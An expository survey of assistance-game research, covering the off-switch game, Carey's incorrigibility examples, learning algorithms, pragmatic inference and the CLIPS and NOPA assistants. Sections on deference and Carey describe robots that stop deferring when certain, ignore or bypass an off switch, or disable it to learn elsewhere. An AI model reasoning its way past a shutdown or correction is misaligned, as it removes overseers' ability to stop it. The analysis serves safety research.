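Waiting is worth more than 1.2, the value of acting without permission, only if *e* is below 4/9, or about 44%. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better to act without permission. The robot gains from deferring only because the person's choice depends on U. An off switch that worked at random would never be worth waiting for. If it let the robot go ahead half the time, for example, waiting would be worth half of 1.2.

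People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the paper models this with a version of the Boltzmann formula. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² · E[slope of π_H] − |μ| · P(the person overrules the robot)

The slope is the rate at which the chance of permission rises with U, so the first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices depend closely on what is at stake. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it just as often but at random. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where deferring is unwise because the car can be fairly sure what it should do and the toddler isn't a good judge of whether to stop.

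*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that normally distributed beliefs and Boltzmann-distributed human errors are usually unrealistic assumptions. It solves the game for any belief and any pattern of error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

### As the assistant becomes more certain

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot learns. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −12, and only the probability that the action is good changes.

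| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 44% |
| 0.90 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1.2% |

If the robot is 99% certain that its action is right, it would overrule a person who is right 95% of the time. If it is completely certain, it gains nothing from deferring even to a perfect judge, and loses by deferring to anyone else. Critics of the approach call this the problem of *fully updated deference*, the title of an article that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites.

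One reply is that an assistant should behave this way if its probabilities are accurate. If an action is good 99 times out of 100 and the person misjudges one time in 20, taking the action is safer than relying on the person's judgment. The robot has stopped deferring because it has already learned what the person could tell it. This reply holds only if the probabilities are accurate, and an off switch is most useful when something in the system is wrong.

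Designers who try to keep the robot uncertain can make it less useful. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. With more uncertainty, it deferred more and achieved less, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. They conclude that a robot will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

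They also point out that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the person at the switch. If it had another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide. In the example above, suppose the robot can run an infallible test that lowers the payoff by 0.5. Running the test first is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, while deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 4.9.

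### Carey's objection

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an off switch shouldn't depend on a correct prior or reward function. The guarantees assume that the robot's belief about θ is right, but a programming error can make it wrong.

In Carey's first game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth 2 − 52θ. The risky route is slightly better if θ is 0 and disastrous if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's code makes it value the risky route at 2 + 52θ. A robot with this error takes the risky route whatever the person recommends, because it calculates that route's value as 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1, both higher than the safe route's value of 1.

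The error and the bad value of θ occur together 5% of the time. Each such case is worth −50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The person can never earn more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does.

An off switch that the robot can choose to obey doesn't help. An order to shut down is evidence that θ is 1, and the faulty robot may interpret that evidence correctly. But it has no reason to stop, because its reward function values the risky route even more when θ is 1. Nothing the robot could learn about θ would change its decision, even though it is uncertain about θ.

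The same failure can come from a wrong prior or a wrong model of the person. In the example with +10 and −12, a robot whose prior rules out the −12 would act at once. A robot that believes the person errs half the time would also act at once, because it would value deferring at 0.6 and acting at 1.2. If the person errs 5% of the time, both robots earn an average of 1.2, when deferring would have earned about 5.5.

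Carey then has the code force the robot to shut down on command, so the person can recommend the safe route and press the switch if the robot goes the other way. This strategy earns 1 when the code is correct and 0 when it isn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can bypass the place where the switch works, the faulty robot does so, and the game has a negative value again.

Two obvious fixes also fail. The first gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then even a robot with correct code switches itself off and never does anything useful. The second gives the robot, on shutdown, exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. The robot then has no reason to avoid the switch as long as doing so would lower its reward, but it will avoid the switch if doing so brings even a small benefit, such as spare parts from the switch itself.

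Milli and colleagues proposed a partial defence in 2017. Their robot follows the person's orders for a fixed number of steps and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the person from then on. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. Its predictions appear perfect, so it passes the check and then chooses the bad action every time.

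Carey proposes a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. Even if the rest of the system has the wrong reward function, prior or list of actions, it should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system could quite feasibly fit within the CIRL framework, but doesn't construct one.

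Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed misspecified models as future work. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation shows that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely, however many orders it sees. The calculation with 6 and 1.2 is therefore a good reason to build assistants that are uncertain about the objective. But it doesn't justify relying on that uncertainty as the only safeguard, because the errors that make an off switch necessary can also remove the robot's reason to obey it.

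### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) presents learning methods in which the assistant needs neither a prior nor a model of the human, so it can't get either wrong. The game consists of many short rounds. In each round, the person sees a preference θ, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

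The assistant never sees θ. It sees the reward for the response it gives, but not what a different response would have earned. The person knows θ and can work out the reward for every possible response.

They measure success by *assistance regret*:

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

A pair consists of a rule that maps the person's preferences to actions and a rule that maps those actions to the assistant's responses. "Best" means best in hindsight, given all the preferences that came up. This is a fairer standard than comparing the players with an assistant that knows θ, because even the best pair has to communicate through the person's actions. The factor α sets how much of the ideal reward the players have to match.

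Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players when α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a change of plan, regret grows only as T^(1/2), and halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds. No method can improve on the T^(1/2) rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

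The difficulty is the number of possible policy pairs, which is 3⁸ × 4³ = 419,904 with eight dishes, three actions for the cook and four responses for the helper. The algorithms use a simpler description, in which the helper commits to one response for each of the cook's actions and the cook then picks the action that gives the best result for the current dish. Each additional combination of action and response helps less when good ones are already available. Problems with such diminishing returns, known as *submodularity*, have efficient methods that guarantee 63% of the best possible value.

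A simple case shows why it is hard to guarantee more. Suppose the reward depends only on what the helper brings, and the cook has two opening moves. The helper can then bring at most two items, one for each move, so finding the best pair of policies means finding the two items that together suit the most dishes. With many moves and items this becomes the *maximum coverage* problem, and Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage unless P = NP. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a corresponding limit for their game. An efficient algorithm with a better factor would imply RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which most theorists doubt. The limit applies even if one planner controls both players, so better communication wouldn't remove it. It is a worst-case limit, and particular games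 may allow much better results.

The two players learn separately. For each action the person can take, the assistant records the rewards its different responses have earned, and it adjusts its choices as the rewards change. The person calculates a good pair of policies, one for each player, and follows the human's policy, changing plans rarely so that the assistant has time to adapt.

The guarantee therefore assumes that the person follows an algorithm, which real users won't do exactly, and that preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The assistant uses no prior over θ or model of the person, so it avoids the errors that Carey describes, but it needs a correct reward after every round. A cook would have to rate each item the helper brought, and a sign error in the ratings would teach the helper to bring the wrong ones. Each round ends after one action and one response.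 Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to longer interactions with a fixed preference, such as a cook making one dish from start to finish.

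## Building with blocks: when the person acts in order to be understood

In the door game, a player who wants the gold has to start by going north, while a player who wants the wood can go north or east. Suppose the two goals are equally likely and the player goes north. If the assistant assumes that players act as if it weren't there, a player who wants the gold is twice as likely to go north as one who wants the wood, so the probability of gold rises from one half to two thirds. If it assumes that players want to be understood, it can be sure the player wants the gold, because a player who wanted the wood would have gone east.

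An observer who reads the move *literally* interprets it as if the player were acting alone, while one who reads it *pragmatically* asks why a player who wanted to be understood would choose it. People often interpret words pragmatically. Someone who hears "I ate some of the cookies" usually concludes that some are left, since a speaker who had finished them would have said "all". When people choose actions partly for what others will conclude from them, researchers call this *pedagogic* behaviour, or teaching.

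People change their actions when they are teaching someone. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 60 people move around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their route. The second group took the more revealing way into the goal on an average of 1.8 of 3 trials, compared with 1.1 for the first group.

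In another experiment, also with 60 people, each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible patterns. People who only had to cross the grid took short routes. People showing someone else which colours were safe walked over several of them and often looped back, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who only had to cross. A standard IRL program also learned the colours better from these demonstrations, even though it doesn't account for the possibility that a person is teaching.

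### Cooking with a partner that expects signals

A pragmatic robot needs a model of how people choose signals, and this seems circular. The person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions people choose. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for an equilibrium, in which the person's choices and the robot's interpretation fit each other. Their person follows the Boltzmann formula with one change:

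π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The value Q now depends on the robot's belief b and includes the effect of the person's action on that belief. The person only wants the right meal, but an action that corrects the robot's belief has a higher value because the robot then helps more. The robot uses the same formula in Bayes' rule to interpret the person's actions.

In one example, the person wants soup but the robot initially believes the dish is salad. The person then waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot concludes that the dish is soup, since a person who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails to work out the dish.

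Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish out of four.

| Person's reliability | Literal robot, person acting as if alone | Pragmatic robot, person who teaches |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never errs | 71% | 100% |

Both the robot and the person differ between the two columns, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the robot's interpretation. There can also be more than one equilibrium. If a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, swapping the buttons' meanings would also be an equilibrium, provided both players knew about the swap. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the obvious convention, but their method has no general rule for finding it.

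Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues made such games much faster to solve in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The coordinator in the assistance game had to compare every possible rule for the person's next move. But any plan for the robot specifies how it will respond to each action the person might take, so the planner can work out the person's best action for each possible goal and ignore the other rules. The number of options to compare at each step falls from |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| to |A_R|, where |A_H| and |A_R| are the numbers of human and robot actions and |Θ| is the number of goals. The method also works for people who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend on the values of their actions.

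With two ingredients and three recipes, the new method found an exact solution in 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster than the old method, which took 394.5 seconds. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds.

Some of the solutions use inaction as a signal. In one game, a sandwich needs one meat and two bread, and a soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, while a person who wants a sandwich does nothing, because preparing bread would help make the sandwich but would also be consistent with wanting soup.

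Malik and colleagues also simulated every combination of person and robot, with four recipes. The table shows the share of meals that were prepared correctly when the people made some mistakes and the robots allowed for those mistakes.

| Person | Robot that expects teaching | Robot that expects a person acting as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 97% | 75% |
| Acts as if alone | 41% | 48% |

The person's behaviour mattered more than the robot's assumption about it. When people made no mistakes and the robots assumed they made none, a person who taught got the right meal every time with either robot. A person acting as if alone got it 74% of the time with the robot that expected teaching and 70% with the other.

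In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot. The robot that expected to be taught did only marginally better overall (p = 0.08), and clearly better only when there were five recipes. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. The researchers told participants which robot expected to be taught, which may have influenced these opinions, though many said they had behaved the same way with both. One said they chose ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

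### Two shapes and a ceiling on belief

Even with faster planning, these games took too long to solve while a person waited. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Lazarski and Fisac identify a class of games where a short calculation finds the best solution. Their example is a game in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks.

The person has placed one block and the robot has put a second on top of it. Two more blocks will complete one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Only the person knows which shape is the goal. The person moves next, and the robot places the last block. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

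Let b be the robot's initial probability for the wide shape. A person who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side. A person acting as if alone who wants the tall shape is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. After a side placement, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape is therefore

b · 1 / (b · 1 + (1 − b) · ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

This calculation assumes that the person never errs. Allowing for mistakes would make the side placement weaker evidence for the wide shape, so the formula gives the literal robot's highest possible belief in that shape. If b is 0.3, this maximum is 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. The robot places its own block at the side only if its belief exceeds one half, so here it places the block on top and completes the tall shape.

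The person can't avoid this by starting on top. A literal robot would then be certain that the goal is the tall shape and would complete it with a block at the side. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape has no move that leads to it. The robot's belief is reasonable given its assumptions, but the person can't correct it.

The ceiling depends on how many equally good moves each goal allows. If the goal allows k and the alternative allows m, including all of those k, it is

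m · b / (m · b + k · (1 − b))

If the tall shape had three good moves instead of two, the ceiling at b = 0.3 would be 0.56, and a side placement would be enough to get the wide shape.

### From a solitary person to a pragmatic robot

Lazarski and Fisac exceed the ceiling with a sequence of four models, each a response to the one before. The numbers below come from applying their formulas with b = 0.3 and the literal robot's own reliability constant set to 1.

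1. **The solitary person** ignores the robot, and chooses between side and top at random when the goal is the tall shape.
2. **The literal robot** assumes a solitary person. It usually makes the move that looks better but sometimes errs. After a side placement, it places its own block at the side with probability 0.46. After a top placement, it places its own block on top with probability 0.12.
3. **The teaching person** predicts these responses. For the wide shape, starting at the side has an expected reward of 0.92 and starting on top −0.24. For the tall shape, starting on top is worth 1.76 and starting at the side 1.08.
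4. **The pragmatic robot** assumes a teaching person. If that person always takes the better option, a side placement can only mean the wide shape and a top placement the tall one. In either case the robot finishes with a block at the side.

The third step relies on the literal robot sometimes making mistakes. If it never did, a person who wanted the wide shape would earn 0 with either move and a person who wanted the tall shape would earn 2 with either, so neither would have a reason to prefer one move. The small chance of a mistake gives each of them a slight preference, which the pragmatic robot turns into a convention.

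One round of this reasoning solves the whole game under two conditions. First, no action can be best for the teaching person under more than one goal. Second, after the signal, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fisac call games that meet both conditions *action-separable*.

In the proof, the person's first action identifies the goal, and from then on the pair earns as much as a fully informed pair would. No strategies can do better, so these are optimal, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. QMDP's assumption that the goal will become known after the next step, which made the kitchen helper wait forever, is correct in these games. Checking the conditions and finding the signals takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

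To test the method, Lazarski and Fisac computed both robots' beliefs in the block game for a range of starting probabilities. As the assumed person became more rational, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's belief approached 1. These calculations confirm the mathematics, but they involved no human participants and so don't show that people would follow the convention.

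Few of the tasks in earlier sections meet the conditions. There must be at least as many distinguishable actions as goals, which rules out a cook with eight possible dishes and three opening moves. The paperclip game doesn't qualify because the person had to give up 0.02 to teach. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work games in which an action narrows down the goals without identifying a single one.

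When one goal starts out unlikely, the convention also requires the robot to assume a very attentive person. At b = 0.3, the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape passes one half once the assumed person's β is just above 1. At b = 0.01, which Lazarski and Fisac use in one of their plots, β must reach about 270. At that b, a person who wants the tall shape gains only 0.017 of a block's reward by starting on top, and the robot has to assume that people almost never overlook this small gain.

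### When the person isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already asked what happens when a robot makes the wrong assumption about the person. They prove that in any game with shared rewards, the four pairings rank as follows, allowing for ties:

1. pragmatic robot, teaching person
2. literal robot, teaching person
3. literal robot, literal person
4. pragmatic robot, literal person

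The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teaching person, so a teaching person does at least as well with it as with the literal robot. A teaching person also does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so a literal person does at least as well with it as with the pragmatic robot. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher is therefore at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for a literal person.

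However, designers choose the robot but not the person, so the ranking doesn't tell them which robot to build for a mixed group. That depends on how many people teach and how large the differences are.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the routes over coloured tiles that Ho and colleagues had collected. With people who were only crossing the grid, the literal robot identified the pattern of safe tiles more often, as expected. It also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage with these people, as it did in simulations with ideal teachers.

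One reason is that people who try to teach don't always do it the way the model predicts. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people crossing the grid, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest acted literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too.

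A mixture of the two models predicted people's routes much better, but giving it to the pragmatic robot didn't improve the robot's guesses. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can be better at prediction but worse at inference. In kitchen terms, suppose three cooks make salad and six make soup. Of the salad cooks, two start by chopping vegetables and one by washing them. Of the soup cooks, two start by washing vegetables and four by boiling water. The robot considers the two dishes equally likely.

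In an accurate model, a third of the cooks making either dish start by washing vegetables, so the robot learns nothing from washing and gives each dish a probability of one half. A second model wrongly puts this share at two thirds for soup-makers. The nine observed actions are four times less probable under the second model, but when a cook washes vegetables, the robot using it gives soup a probability of two thirds, which matches how often soup is the right answer. The second model leads to a better inference about the dish because its error happens to cancel the robot's mistaken assumption that the dishes are equally common.

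The tile data are limited as evidence about robots because the teachers were addressing another person and got no feedback on what the learner had understood. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020), 48 participants placed symbols on a grid to convey a pattern to a robot, which gave feedback by displaying its best guess after each symbol. Participants, who weren't told how the robots differed, needed about five symbols with a pragmatic robot and eight with a literal one, and 77% found the pragmatic robot easier to work with.

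This result is good evidence that untrained people can communicate with a pragmatic machine, but the task was well suited to it. Placing a symbol served only to inform the robot, so people had no reason to act as if they were alone. Adding a block to a structure or an ingredient to a bowl also advances the task, so the robot can't be sure the person meant to communicate anything by it. A system can also keep looking for hidden meaning when there is none. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three language models mostly kept interpreting a literal speaker pragmatically even after feedback suggested this was a mistake.

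### Does a more responsive robot answer the objection?

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, "regardless of modeling accuracy", and so gives the person more control over the outcome. Their block game can test this reply against the objection. The table shows how often the pair completes the right shape if 30% of people want the wide one, the robot knows this, and nobody makes mistakes.

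| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as if alone | 70% | 65% |
| Teaches | 70% | 100% |

The literal robot always completes the tall shape, which is right for 70% of people. The pragmatic robot satisfies everyone who teaches. If nobody teaches, it still satisfies the 30% who want the wide shape, but it completes the wrong shape for half of those who want the tall one, because that half happen to start at the side.

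These figures agree with Milli and Dragan's ranking, so the reply doesn't refute their theorem. But the pragmatic robot can gain much more here than it can lose, and it does better on average if more than one person in seven teaches. That threshold rises when the goal is rarer. If only 10% of people want the wide shape, the literal robot is right 90% of the time, and the pragmatic robot is right only 55% of the time with people who don't teach. More than 78% of people would then have to teach for the pragmatic robot to do better. If only 1% want the wide shape, the threshold is 98%.

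The reply is stronger when the robot's initial probabilities are wrong. Suppose the robot estimates that 10% of people want the wide shape, but half actually do. The literal robot is then right only half the time, even with people who teach, while the pragmatic robot is right 75% of the time even if nobody teaches. A pragmatic reading therefore protects against a wrong estimate of what people want, though a literal reading is still safer when the robot's model of how they communicate is wrong.

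The two robots also differ in whether a person can correct a mistake the next time. A person who wants the tall shape and gets the wide one from a pragmatic robot can start on top next time without losing anything. A person who wants the wide shape and works with the literal robot has no better move, as long as the robot's starting belief stays the same. Lazarski and Fisac call the pragmatic robot *corrigible* because the person can steer it to either shape. This is narrower than obeying an off switch, since it covers only goals that are already on the robot's list.

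The reply shows a real advantage, but it doesn't make the robot's assumption about the person safe. A robot can reduce the risk by inferring how people communicate as well as what they want. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) did this with written advice about mushrooms. Their program earned an average reward of 0.94, compared with 0.79 for one that took the advice literally.

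In the block game, the robot could also avoid the problem with its first move, which Lazarski and Fisac treat as arbitrary because both shapes include a block on top of the first one and a block beside it. Suppose b is 0.3 and the robot places its first block at the side. The tall shape now needs two more blocks on top, and the wide shape needs one on top and one at the side. If the person places a block on top, the literal robot's belief in the tall shape rises from 0.7 to 0.82, and it finishes the tall shape. If the person places one at the side, the robot knows that the goal is the wide shape and finishes it.

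The person can now make either shape, and a pragmatic robot would make the same moves. Even if nobody teaches, the pair gets the right shape 85% of the time, compared with 70% and 65% after the other first move. The robot can always arrange this by starting with the block that leaves more ways to finish the less likely shape. Ghose and colleagues use the term *critical decision points* for situations in which people with different goals would act differently, and their cooking robot steers the task toward them.

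## Doors, keys and gems: combining an ambiguous instruction with observed actions

The person in the block game could communicate only by placing blocks. People who work together usually talk as well, and they leave out what they expect the other person to infer. "Can you pass me the red key?" is clear enough if only one red key is useful to the speaker, even when three are within reach.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant built to follow ambiguous instructions. The main test is a puzzle game in which a person wants one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors. A key opens doors of its own colour and works only once. The robot can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors, but it can't pick up gems, and it doesn't know which gem the person wants.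 The person takes a few steps and gives one instruction, and then the robot has to help.

### Scoring a plan by actions and words

CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both players and expects the robot to do its part. It therefore doesn't need the back-and-forth reasoning of the pragmatic robot in the block game. It calculates the probability that the person wants each gem as follows.

1. For each gem, CLIPS computes a joint plan, such as "the robot fetches the red key and the person opens the door". All gems start out equally likely.
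2. When the person acts, CLIPS multiplies each gem's weight by the probability of that action under the plan. The probability comes from the Boltzmann formula, applied to the two players' actions together.
3. When the person speaks, CLIPS looks ahead in each plan for actions worth mentioning, such as picking up a key. It lists the commands that a person could form from up to three of them. A language model then estimates how likely somebody with each command in mind would be to use those exact words.
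4. CLIPS multiplies each weight by the resulting probability of the words, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

For a single step, the update is

new weight ∝ old weight · P(action | plan) · Σ_c P(words | c) · P(c | plan)

where c runs over the possible commands. The language model never guesses the goal. It only judges whether a sentence is a natural way of expressing a command like "robot, hand me a key that is red". The command doesn't specify which red key, so CLIPS has to get that from the plan.

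Suppose the person's goal could be any of three gems, and the person steps left and asks for the red key. The probabilities in the first two columns are invented.

| Gem | Probability of the step | Probability of the words | Belief from the step alone | Belief from the words alone | Belief from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.6 | 0.02 | 43% | 49% | 72% |
| Blue | 0.6 | 0.001 | 43% | 2% | 4% |
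| Green | 0.2 | 0.02 | 14% | 49% | 24% |

The observed step is equally likely whether the goal is the yellow gem or the blue one, and the instruction is equally likely whether it is yellow or green. Combining the two makes yellow three times as likely as any other gem.

Because CLIPS infers a whole plan, it can also do more than the person asked. In one puzzle, the person requests a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both. In a simulated household, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" CLIPS has to infer that the person needs three of each.

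CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the update, as Javdani and colleagues did with the robot arm. Otherwise, it might treat not having moved yet as evidence that the person wanted a gem they could get without help.

### Tests against people and simpler assistants

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 puzzles and 25 household problems, many with deliberately ambiguous or incomplete instructions. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the actions or only the words, and with a literal assistant that carried out the instruction without considering the goal. They also gave GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model, the rules and a picture of each puzzle.

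For the puzzles, 100 people watched the same actions, read the same instructions, and chose the likely gems and the best way to help. Each puzzle received 50 ratings.

| Puzzle results | Probability given to the true gem | Share of chosen help that was right | Length of the whole plan (CLIPS = 1) | Correlation with people's guesses about the gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |
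| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Literal, most efficient reading | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | 0.10 |

No method could give the true gem a probability of 1 every time, because some puzzles don't contain enough evidence. In the household problems, which had 6 to 12 possible goals, CLIPS gave the true one a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. GPT-4V often misread the map, for example by overlooking which gems were behind which doors. Current models are much stronger, so its score is weak evidence of how well they would do.

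In the main experiment, the actions-only assistant did badly partly because the assistants stopped updating their beliefs once the person had given the instruction. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let them keep watching, the actions-only assistant's plans in the puzzles shortened from 1.68 to 1.15 times the length of CLIPS's, and the share of its help that was right rose from 0.43 to 0.88. The instruction is therefore most valuable early on, before the person's later actions reveal the same information.

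A program played the person while the assistants helped, and the human raters only judged what they saw, so these results don't show how well CLIPS would work with somebody who changed plans or spoke carelessly.

### Averaging over goals or sampling one

CLIPS uses QMDP, which here means taking the action with the lowest average cost over all the hypotheses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with an assistant that has the same beliefs but picks one goal at random, according to its probability, and follows the plan for it.

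The difference is clearest in a puzzle with two red doors, where the person asks the robot to unlock "a red door" without saying which. Door 2 is on the most efficient route to the blue gem, the most likely goal, but opening it can put the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems. The averaging assistant opens Door 3, while the sampling assistant opens Door 2 instead 66% of the time. An assistant that always helped with the most likely goal would presumably open Door 2 every time, though the experiment didn't include one.

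An example with invented penalties shows why averaging favours Door 3. Suppose the goal is the blue gem with probability 2/3 and the green gem with probability 1/3. Going through Door 2 carries a penalty of 10 if the goal is blue and 100 if it is green, for failing to reach the gem. Going through Door 3 carries a penalty of 12 if the goal is blue and 10 if it is green.

- Door 2: 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 100 = 40
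- Door 3: 2/3 × 12 + 1/3 × 10 = 11.3

With these costs, the assistant would have to be about 98% sure of blue before it chose Door 2. Sampling has an expected cost of 2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 11.3 = 30.4.

In a single choice like this, sampling can never do better than averaging when both are judged by the assistant's own estimates. The expected cost of sampling is a mixture of the expected costs of the actions it might choose, while averaging always picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Sampling can do better only if the assistant's estimates are wrong.

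This happened in one puzzle, where the person's inefficient moves led CLIPS to infer the wrong gem. The averaging assistant confidently did the wrong thing, while the sampling assistant sometimes drew the right gem and helped. The cost estimates can also be wrong, as they were for waiting in the kitchen example. A sampling helper would never wait there, because waiting isn't the best action for any dish. It would fetch the bowl with probability 0.4 and the pot with probability 0.6, saving 2.6 minutes on average. That is less than the 3.0 minutes saved by always fetching the pot, but more than a QMDP helper saves if it waits until its help is useless.

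An assistant that averages over the possible gems also acts more decisively than one that samples them. When several gems are likely and one key is useful for all of them, the averaging assistant fetches that key, whereas the sampling assistant may pursue a different key for each gem it draws.

| Method | Puzzles: share of help that was right | Puzzles: plan length | Household: share of help that was right | Household: plan length |
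|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Sampling one goal | 0.91 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 1.22 |

Sampling reduced performance more in the household problems, where CLIPS was less sure of the goal. A sampled goal was the true one 63% of the time there, compared with 74% in the puzzles. This is fairly direct evidence for planning with the whole distribution, since the two assistants had identical beliefs and differed only in how they acted.

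CLIPS can't ask which door the person means, and QMDP is a poor way to decide when a question is worthwhile. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest fixing this by planning over future beliefs. CLIPS also has to list every goal and every possible command, which becomes impractical as their number grows.

### Proposing goals with a neural network

In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) had already built a household helper for a larger set of goals. The tasks include setting a table, loading a dishwasher and stocking a fridge, and varying the objects, quantities and locations gives 661 possible goals. The helper sees what the person does but receives no instructions.

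NOPA considers only 20 goals at a time, possibly with repeats, which a neural network proposes based on how the home has changed since the start. For each one, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps. If the person then does something that isn't in the prediction, NOPA drops that proposal. When none are left, or the 15 steps are up, the network proposes 20 more. Dropping a proposal after one unexpected action is as strict as the rule in Fern and Tadepalli's door-opening assistant, but NOPA's network can propose the same goal again later.

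The helper then looks for a useful subgoal, such as getting a plate onto the kitchen table. Candidates come from the predicted steps as well as from the final goals, so they include things that happen on the way, like the person holding a plate. NOPA scores a subgoal e by

V(e) = p(e) · max(L_person − L_helper, 0) − L_helper − 5 · (extra disorder)

Here p(e) is the share of the hypotheses that include e, and L_person and L_helper are the numbers of steps the person and the helper would each need to achieve e. The last term discourages the helper from moving things unnecessarily.

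Suppose all 20 hypotheses involve plates, but 12 put them on the kitchen table and 8 on the coffee table. The helper could put a plate on the kitchen table in 10 steps, and the person would need 30. It could hand the person a plate in 8 steps, and the person would need 20 to get one alone. If the disorder is the same either way, the scores are

- kitchen table: 0.6 × 20 − 10 = 2
- hand it over: 1.0 × 12 − 8 = 4

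The helper hands over the plate, which is useful wherever the person wants it. Once the plate goes on the kitchen table in at least 15 of the 20 hypotheses, taking it there scores higher than handing it over. Puig and colleagues observed NOPA handing objects over in this way, and putting back a fork after inferring that the person needed no more.

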